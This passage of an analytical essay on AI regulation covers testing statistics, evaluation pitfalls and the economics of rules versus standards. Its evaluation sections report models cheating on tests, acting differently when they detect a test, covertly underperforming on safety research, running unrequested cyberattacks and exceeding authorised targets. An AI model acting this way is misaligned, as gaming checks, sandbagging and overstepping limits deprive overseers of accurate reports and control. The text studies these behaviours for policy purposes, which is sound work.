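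Developers' tests are usually much smaller than this. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that found no "misgrading" in 2,800 runs of a model trained against deceptive behaviour. By the formula above, the true rate could still be about one in 930. In their own example, 2,000 runs typically produced no failures before or after safety training, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped.

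The formula also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of how people will use the model, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. Someone who finds a jailbreak can send it thousands of times and post it online, so a prompt that would appear once in a million test runs can quickly become common.

Ordinary use also changes as people give a model new tasks or connect it to new software. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a prompt shifted leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Three million runs of the same 1,000 prompts would therefore provide a lot of evidence about how a model responds to those prompts, but much less about how it responds to new ones.

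Model updates are also a problem because, strictly speaking, an updated model is a new model with no test runs. If a developer can run a million trials a week but updates its model every two weeks, it will never finish the three million trials for any version. The developer could argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for earlier results to count, but then its safety claim depends on that argument as well as on the number of trials.

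Researchers have recently found ways to estimate rare failures with far fewer runs. Reichherzer and colleagues compare how likely a model is to produce each next word before and after safety training. They shift the safety-trained model's probabilities toward those of the original model, and then further in the same direction, until failures are common enough to count. They then use the probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the safety-trained model, and extrapolate to that model's failure rate.

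In one example, a small model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. The amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, which was enough to estimate the much lower failure rates of the two real versions. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate the researchers had measured directly. The method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 using around 1,000 labelled runs and a preliminary scan that takes little compute, while direct counting could take hundreds of thousands of runs.

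In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and periodically shift their testing towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure. A third approach, importance sampling, uses an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that this correction can go badly wrong if the altered model seldom fails in the ways the original does.

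These methods could be very useful to auditors, but a regulator would have to allow for their errors. If the limit were one failure in 100,000 and estimates were usually right to within a factor of three, the regulator might require an estimate below one in 300,000. It would still sometimes approve a model over the limit. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues also needs the full word probabilities of both versions, which only the developer has unless the model is open-weight. It estimates how often a specified failure follows a given prompt, so it can't find failures nobody has thought of or prompts attackers have yet to write.

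### Capability is not the same as harm

It is much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it almost never will. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 11 and 12. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's true success rate in that test is at least 78%.

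It is harder to tell how much this ability would matter outside the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. A configuration error also let them start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

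Other features of the test suggest that its scores may understate what models can do. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI thought that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the scores as a minimum. AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

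A capability score measures only part of the risk. Harm also depends on who can use the model, whether its filters stop them and whether the victim notices in time. Better filters could greatly reduce the risk without changing the score, so a legal limit on the score would give developers no credit for improving them.

Tests of behaviour raise a different problem when people disagree about what counts as harmful. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists judged the safety of models' answers about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator could still average their ratings and set a pass mark, but a different group of psychiatrists might pass different models. The paper concludes from the low agreement that researchers need to define the concept better, not that they should stop trying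 to measure it.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold can establish that a measurement is valid. It proposes that institutions instead justify each important claim they make about a system with evidence suited to its use. This approach seems right for general-purpose models, though it gives up much of the certainty that makes a numerical standard attractive.

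### How the set-up changes the score

The evaluator METR measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

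| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. That judgement seems reasonable, but a company facing a legal penalty would want to know how a regulator had reached a similar one.

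Cheating should count as failure if a regulator wants to know whether a model can do honest work, but some kinds of cheating look more like success if the aim is to learn what the model could achieve when nobody enforces the rules. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs.

The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's features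 preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while a developer's own harness shows what its model can do with tools built for it. People can easily mix the two up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits it made this comparison itself. OpenAI had already reported in July that enabling two settings tripled its scores on the same benchmark (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

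A law could deal with part of this problem by specifying the harness, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating, but any fixed choice will become outdated. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A regulator could underestimate every later model if it froze those limits in 2026, but raising them repeatedly would make it hard to compare new models with old ones.

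### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it can change the behaviour that a tester is trying to measure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

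Some of this large improvement may disappear in real use. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning and let the models continue from there, covert actions became less common if the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. Remarks about being tested can also become more frequent as training continues, and over one stretch they rose from 2% to 20.6%.

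During testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 either flagged a suspected test or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its better scores.

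Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests across conditions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models, in which detecting a test and behaving differently because of it often did not occur together. A regulator therefore shouldn't dismiss every result from a model that can recognise tests. It would have to check how much each model's behaviour changes, since this may vary between models.

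Evaluation awareness might also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave badly because it has detected a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. Testers may not know which way the score is wrong, so they can't simply add a fixed correction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess whether one advanced model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

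A model can also score below its actual ability. OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in whether they were described as safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others, according to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitors hadn't flagged similar underperformance in real work as misalignment. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically, and suggested that it found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. A test of dangerous capabilities would give too low a reading if a model underperformed in the same way, whatever the cause.

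### What changes when a score has legal force

The problems described so far can arise even when everybody wants an accurate result. But a law that lets a developer sell a model only if it passes a test also gives the developer a reason to look for the easiest way to pass. Without being as dishonest as Volkswagen was, the developer could train its model on tasks that closely resemble the test, choose the most favourable harness the rules allow, or keep trying until it gets a good result.

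Retaking a noisy test can make an unsafe model much more likely to pass. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt. If the developer takes the test five times and submits only the best result, and the attempts are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator could prevent this by counting every attempt, but it would have to know about practice runs too.

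Training against the measure is a worse problem, because it can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. A law that limited how often a model's written reasoning could contain signs of deception would pressure developers to train against that reasoning.

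METR found some undesirable behaviour in Sol, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that it was so visible. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is hard to build into a performance standard, which normally treats a lower measured failure rate as better.

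Tests with legal force would also need independent testers. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that this review covered only confidentiality, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

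Secret tests that the regulator changes regularly would help, as would surprise retests after release. But they are expensive, and tests are harder to keep secret when the model being tested may look for the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* also warns that thresholds intended as a minimum could become "compliance checkboxes". The thresholds it proposes concern how consistent a measurement is, so a test could meet them and still measure the wrong thing.

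### Where measurement works better

Comparisons between models avoid some of these difficulties. If two models take the same test under the same conditions, a flaw in the test may affect both about equally, so the ranking can be informative even when neither score predicts real behaviour well.

In September, AISI reported how often three OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra did so 29.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, and it considered the test's main limitation to be that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation. Even so, a nearly fivefold increase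 from one model to the next is a good reason to investigate.

Astra did worse than Sol on one test, but that isn't a good enough reason to declare it the less safe model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did, so this test ranks the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But if a law required each new model to be no more likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions, Astra would pass under one test and fail under the other.

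Safety outcomes are easier to measure for driverless cars. Serious crashes are hard to hide, mileage shows how much a car has been used, and human drivers provide a baseline for comparison. American regulators also require companies to report certain crashes, so they don't rely entirely on what companies choose to publish.

Early researchers were pessimistic about measuring even the safety of driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate it. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death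 rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Test driving couldn't settle the question before cars went on sale. But injuries are much more common than deaths, and companies have since gathered data by carrying passengers. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

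These differences are large, and imperfect comparisons with human drivers are unlikely to explain all of them. The data provide much weaker evidence about deaths. Even no deaths in 56.7 million miles would show only that the death rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo also updated its software during this period, so the total combines the records of several versions.

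A regulator could try to collect similar data on language models by requiring developers to report serious incidents and the amount of use. This would be worth doing, but AI incidents are harder to notice than crashes, and use is harder to measure than miles driven. A mile of city driving is a fairly consistent unit, while a request to a model might be for a recipe or for two days of work by an agent.

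### Which outcomes can support a legal limit

Whether a measurement is good enough depends on its legal consequences. If failing a test means that a company can't sell its product, the test has to reliably pass safe products and fail unsafe ones. If failing only leads to an expert review, some false alarms are acceptable. The table sorts outcomes on that basis.

| Outcome | What testers can establish now | Reasonable legal use |
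|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per mile in a driverless fleet | The rate in ordinary use, compared with human drivers | Binding limit |
| Time taken to stop a model in a drill | How often the developer meets the target | Binding limit |
| A filter's failure rate on hidden examples of known harmful requests | The rate for one version of the system, down to perhaps one in 1,000 | Binding limit, with retesting after updates |
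| Dangerous capabilities, such as attacking a defended network | A minimum level of ability | Trigger for scrutiny |
| Unauthorised actions in a simulation | The rate in that simulation, and a change from earlier models | Trigger for scrutiny |
| Time that skilled testers need to find a jailbreak | How hard the model was for that panel to defeat | Trigger for scrutiny |
| One-in-a-million failures under deliberate attack | Very little | No numerical limit yet |
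| Absence of harmful aims, or the chance of a catastrophe | Very little | No numerical limit yet |

The binding limits are modest enough to test. A developer would need about 300 drills without a failure to show that a shutdown control misses its target less than 1% of the time, which is tedious but possible. Showing that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Passing both tests would still not show that the model is safe overall.

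Triggers can use much rougher measurements, provided a regulator doesn't set them at a level where small measurement choices decide the result. For example, a trigger set at a time horizon of ten hours would have led to scrutiny of Sol under all three of METR's estimates. At 100 hours, the result would have depended on whether METR counted cheating as success. A regulator could reduce the risk of missing a dangerous model by testing each model in several set-ups and using the highest credible score.

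A high capability score should also count for more than a low one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so there, while a model that fails may have had too small a budget, recognised the test or performed below its ability. A high score is therefore a sensible reason to start an investigation, but a low score is not enough to rule out the capability and end one.

No trigger can cover a failure that nobody has thought to test for. AISI built its September evaluation partly from lessons from earlier incidents, and thinks such methods can be scaled up substantially. But it calls finding failures that haven't occurred in any previous model "an urgent and open technical question".

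## What it costs to make a legal duty precise

Choosing the numbers in a binding limit or a trigger well takes research and negotiation. A legislature can avoid most of this expense by telling developers to take reasonable care, but each developer then has to work out what that means, and a court may have to work it out again after an accident. According to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), lawmakers should add precision only as long as it saves more than it costs.

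*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) became the usual account of the trade-off. A precise rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance. An open-ended duty usually costs more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. The judge also settles what the duty required only after they have acted. A developer that releases a model in March might learn from a judge three years later how much testing it should have done.

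Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A precise rule can be one line or a hundred pages long, and a court applying an open-ended duty can consider few facts or many. When people complain that a rule is crude, the legislature may just have written a short one. A longer rule could treat different cases differently and still fix the content in advance, though it would take more work to write and read.

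### When a precise rule pays for itself

Lawmakers pay to write a rule once, but the savings come every time somebody uses it. The number of cases above which the precise rule is cheaper is therefore:

extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

A "case" here is any occasion on which someone has to decide what the duty requires, such as when a developer plans a release or a regulator or judge reviews one.

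Take some invented figures. A precise rule on testing AI agents costs $20 million to write and $0.3 million per case to apply. An open-ended duty costs $2 million to write and $1.5 million per case. The break-even point is:

(20 − 2) ÷ (1.5 − 0.3) = 18 ÷ 1.2 = 15 cases

| Cases before the law needs replacing | Total cost of the precise rule | Total cost of the open-ended duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $23 million | $17 million |
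| 15 | $24.5 million | $24.5 million |
| 25 | $27.5 million | $39.5 million |

Now suppose there are five cases a year and developers change their methods so much that the rule is obsolete after two years. The rule then applies to only ten cases and costs $6 million more than the open-ended duty would have. It would have to last three years to break even.

The regulator could also update the rule. Over six years there would be 30 cases, and the open-ended duty would cost $47 million. The precise rule would cost $29 million plus the cost of two revisions, so it would be cheaper if each revision cost less than $9 million. An agency would probably spend more than that if it had to repeat most of its original research each time, but it might spend far less if it only had to change a number in a table.

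Writing precise rules for frontier AI developers seems hard to justify. There are few of them, so each rule would apply to few cases, and they differ from one another. Some publish their models' weights and others don't, and a monitoring rule designed for models that reason in words may not suit one that does more of its reasoning internally. A regulator might have to write several rules, each covering two or three companies, and then rewrite them when those companies changed their methods.

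Schuett and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators begin mostly with principles and add more rules over time. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. In the break-even model, these assumptions make precise rules expensive to write well. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

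The result can reverse for the many companies that deploy AI in similar ways. Suppose 2,000 employers use AI to sort job applications. Each spends $20,000 a year working out what an open-ended duty requires, and a precise rule would reduce this to $5,000. If the rule still costs $18 million more to write, it breaks even in its first year with 1,200 employers. With 2,000, it saves a net $12 million that year, so it would be worth writing even if the legislature replaced it a year later.

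Whether a precise rule is worth writing depends on how many decisions it governs, not how many companies, and frontier developers make some decisions very often. Under a duty to report "serious" incidents, OpenAI would have had to judge separately whether each of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges was serious. A precise definition of a reportable incident could therefore soon save more work than it took to write, even if it applied to only five developers.

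The number of cases also depends on how courts apply the open-ended duty. If a court explains clearly in the first judgment how much testing is reasonable, later developers can follow it, and the cost per case falls. The lawsuit has then produced something close to a precise rule. This works best when later cases resemble the first, which is less likely if the technology has changed by the time the court decides.

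### A precise rule can be precisely wrong

The break-even model includes only the cost of writing and applying the law. For frontier AI, those costs may be tiny compared with the harm from an accident, so a rule that saves a few million dollars in legal fees could still be a very bad choice.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, draws loosely on Ehrlich and Posner's work to show what a drafter gains and loses in choosing how precise to make a rule. His main example is a real American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. He compares it with a ban on flying if the pilot "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", and with a set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

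Diver judges these versions by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its audience agrees on what the words mean, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is easy to understand and apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones fly. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to match the aim, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might separate safe from unsafe pilots well, though they would be laborious to use.

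Exceptions don't remove the problem. Exempting pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, while exempting those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes selects for athletes. The regulator kept the limit at 60 for decades, until Congress raised it to 65 in 2007.

A drafter may struggle to judge a duty on these qualities just by reading it. Diver suggests giving people in the rule's intended audience a set of hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another would measure transparency, their agreement with the drafter would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He regards these as expensive proxies, but an AI regulator could run a small version by asking safety staff at several developers whether ten imaginary test plans satisfied a draft duty. If they split evenly on most of the plans, the regulator would know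 that the draft was vaguer than it looked.

The break-even formula can also include errors in the rule. Suppose the precise rule requires a slightly wrong precaution, which adds a 1% chance per case of an accident costing $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million per case, more than the $1.2 million that the rule saves. Each additional case would then add to the net expected loss, so no number of cases would make the rule worthwhile.

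But people also misinterpret open-ended duties. If developers' misreadings add the same 1% chance of an accident, the precise rule saves $3.2 million per case and breaks even at the sixth. In Diver's terms, making a rule more transparent may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification, and a legislature has to guess which will be worse. Careless developers are probably the bigger danger for access controls, where specialists know roughly what works, but for training methods the bigger danger may be a regulator who writes the wrong rule.

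Diver's analysis supports conflicting approaches to frontier AI. He expects lawmakers to prefer transparent rules when harmful conduct is easy to conceal, as it is in a developer's internal testing, because clear rules are easier to enforce. He also expects them to prefer flexible or intricate rules when mistakes about whom or what to cover have serious consequences, as they do with AI.

His account also explains why so many AI bills are vague. A large body such as a legislature finds it hard to agree on details, so it tends to choose wording that postpones the argument. Members of Congress who disagree about how much risk to accept can all vote to prohibit "imminent catastrophic risk". Licensing conditions tend to be vague because they require an official to predict how somebody will behave, which is hard to reduce to a simple test.

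### How firms respond to an uncertain duty

When a legal duty is open-ended, firms can't be sure how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty may make them cautious, but Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, that it can also make them careless, even if they are indifferent to risk and courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

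In their model, a firm chooses how risky its conduct will be, x. The expected harm is L(x), and F(x) is the chance that a court will find that the conduct broke the law. If the firm has to pay for all the harm when it loses, its expected bill is F(x)L(x). At the level of risk that is best for society, two effects pull against each other:

[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

The first term is the extra harm from taking slightly more risk, multiplied by the chance that the firm won't have to pay for it, and it encourages too little care. The second is the rise in the firm's chance of losing, multiplied by the entire bill, and it encourages too much care. The firm takes more risk than it should if the expression is positive, and more care than the benefits justify if it is negative.

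In a hypothetical example, a developer chooses between light, moderate and heavy safety testing, and moderate testing has the lowest total cost to society. If the law clearly required moderate testing, the developer would choose it, paying $10 million for the tests and nothing in damages.

Suppose instead that the law requires "reasonable" testing. In the first version, courts are fairly predictable, and the developer's chance of being held liable is 95% with light testing, 50% with moderate testing and 5% with heavy testing. In the second, courts are very unpredictable, and the chances are 55%, 50% and 45%. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

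| Testing | Cost of tests | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, fairly predictable courts | Developer's expected cost, very unpredictable courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 25 | 25 | 23.75 | 13.75 |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Heavy | 14 | 7 | 21 | 14.35 | 17.15 |

The developer chooses heavy testing when courts are fairly predictable, because an extra $4 million almost eliminates its chance of having to pay. If courts are very unpredictable, it chooses light testing because better tests barely reduce that chance. A vague duty can produce the extra caution its supporters want, but only if firms believe that courts can recognise good precautions. That may be unrealistic while specialists disagree about which precautions are good.

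The effect of uncertainty also depends on how damages are measured. Sometimes a court can tell how much harm a firm would have caused even with due care, and charges a careless firm only for the excess. A firm that just misses the required level of care then pays very little, so firms have no incentive to be overcautious. Calfee and Craswell find that in this case uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care, but not too much.

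Economists often recommend doubling the damages if firms are caught half the time. Calfee and Craswell show that such a multiplier is correct when courts charge only for the excess harm, but too large when they charge for all of it. In some cases courts should even reduce the damages. The alternative is to deliberately set the official standard higher or lower than the ideal, though Calfee and Craswell admit that little is known about how this would affect actual verdicts.

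Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Developers can surely afford lawyers, but a company can handle uncertainty well by leaving out a precaution it concludes wouldn't help it in court.

Later work gives regulators some reasons to reduce uncertainty where they can. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that lower uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions and also leaves them better off. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) finds that more uncertainty hurts firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that an authority is more likely to act against larger violations. AI enforcement will probably be targeted, since a regulator with a small staff would presumably start with the worst cases. Frontier developers may therefore have their own reasons to ask for clearer duties, even strict ones.

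Firms also have to spend money to learn what the law requires. Under an open-ended duty, 2,000 employers may each pay a lawyer to research nearly the same question. A regulator that answers it in a published rule does the research once for everyone. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as a rule requires when it is cheaper to look up. A small business that can't afford advice may guess what an open-ended duty requires, and its guess may be far from what a court would decide.

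*Probabilistic Compliance* argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. This could happen if lawyers who see many clients learn which violations go unpunished and pass that knowledge on. AI developers might then worry much less about a duty in its fifth year than in its first.

### New conduct and evasion

Precise rules are easier both to follow and to avoid. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 chip exceeded both. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was much the same chip with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a version of its more powerful H100 that also had a reduced connection speed.

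Nvidia had obeyed the rule as written. The government closed the gap a year later by dropping the connection-speed test and controlling chips by processing performance alone. By then Chinese companies had bought many of the modified chips, and the AI developer DeepSeek said it used them to train the model it released in December 2024.

A rule can also fail to cover new conduct even when nobody is trying to avoid the rule. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing is probably an example. A judge applying a duty of reasonable care could have taken the Hugging Face attack into account without a change in the law.

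A legislature can add a general clause against evasion. Congress did this in 2010, when it wrote into the tax code that certain transactions must have a real economic effect and a substantial purpose besides avoiding tax. Such a clause makes loopholes riskier to use, but it also removes some of the certainty that the detailed rules were meant to provide, because taxpayers who follow every rule can't always be sure they have complied.

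### Compute thresholds

Many AI laws apply to developers based on how much computation went into training their models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

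6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is therefore above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Two officials doing this calculation would almost certainly agree, without having to predict what the model could do. The threshold is about as transparent and accessible as the pilots' age limit.

A threshold based on training computation also shares the age limit's main weakness, because computation is only a proxy for danger. Guha and colleagues warn that criteria for registering models may not track risk, and cite a model built to discover drugs. When its developers set it to look for toxic substances instead, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours on an ordinary company server. No plausible threshold aimed at frontier developers would cover such a model.

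The proxy also gets worse with time. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling was halving about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14. At the central rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. It could then fall below a threshold that covers today's equally capable model.

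Developers have found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. A threshold set between those two amounts of computation would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, and many were no longer close to the frontier. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing costs would still apply mainly to the biggest spenders, because the same money buys more operations as computing gets cheaper. But the models just below that threshold would become more capable every year.

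The EU has tried to compensate for this. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate one below it that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. These provisions make the law more accurate, but they require the case-by-case judgements that a threshold is supposed to avoid. Diver similarly predicted that requests for exceptions to the pilots' rule could consume many of the resources that a simple age limit saved.

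Compute thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide who has to meet a fairly light duty, such as notifying a regulator or submitting a model for testing. If the threshold covers a harmless model, one company does some unnecessary paperwork, and if it misses a dangerous one, the regulator has to find that model by other means. Thresholds would be a poor way to decide which models a company may release. They therefore work well with open-ended duties, where a precise number can determine which companies are covered and a more flexible test can determine what those companies have to do.

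### Could machines write the details?

Lawmakers might not have to choose between precision and flexibility if someone could cheaply work out the right answer for every situation in advance. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that computers would do this. The legislature would state a goal, and software would turn it into a specific instruction, called a microdirective, for each person and situation. Instead of a general speed limit or a duty to drive reasonably, a driver would see a speed limit set for their experience, the road and the weather.

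An AI developer might submit its test results, security arrangements and release plans for a model to a government system, which would list the precautions required for that model. The developer would know its duties before acting, as under a precise rule, but the duties would fit its circumstances, as under an open-ended duty. The list could change as soon as new evidence arrived.

Cheaper analysis can favour either precise rules or open-ended duties, because it helps people both write the rules and apply the duties. In the earlier example, suppose software that predicts court decisions cuts the cost of the open-ended duty from $1.5 million to $0.5 million per case. The precise rule then saves only $0.2 million per case, and the break-even point rises from 15 cases to 90. If software also cuts the cost of writing the rule from $20 million to $5 million, the break-even point returns to 15.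 The effect depends on whether software is better at drafting precise rules or at helping people apply open-ended duties.

Frank Fagan and Saul Levmore made a more basic criticism of the proposal in 2019. They argued that machine learning is much less impressive when the future is unlike the past, and that open-ended duties can then be better than rules. Traffic authorities have records of millions of crashes on roads that change slowly, but an AI regulator would have records of a few dozen serious incidents, many involving models that developers have since replaced. Software trained on the regulator's records might produce very precise instructions, but there would be little reason to think they were right.

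A machine would also need a clear goal. Casey and Niblett leave the choice of goal to lawmakers, who often agree on a word without agreeing on its meaning. Guha and colleagues point out that fairness has several technical interpretations, which can conflict. If a legislature told a system to make AI "fair" or "acceptably safe", whoever configured the software would have to choose a definition, and might settle a political question without anyone noticing.

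Constant updating also makes it harder for developers to plan. A company preparing for a training run that will take months needs to know what the law will require at the end, and an instruction that can change every day doesn't help much. The company might also submit slightly different plans until it found the cheapest one the system would approve. The regulator could limit the number of submissions, but developers with honest questions would then get fewer answers.

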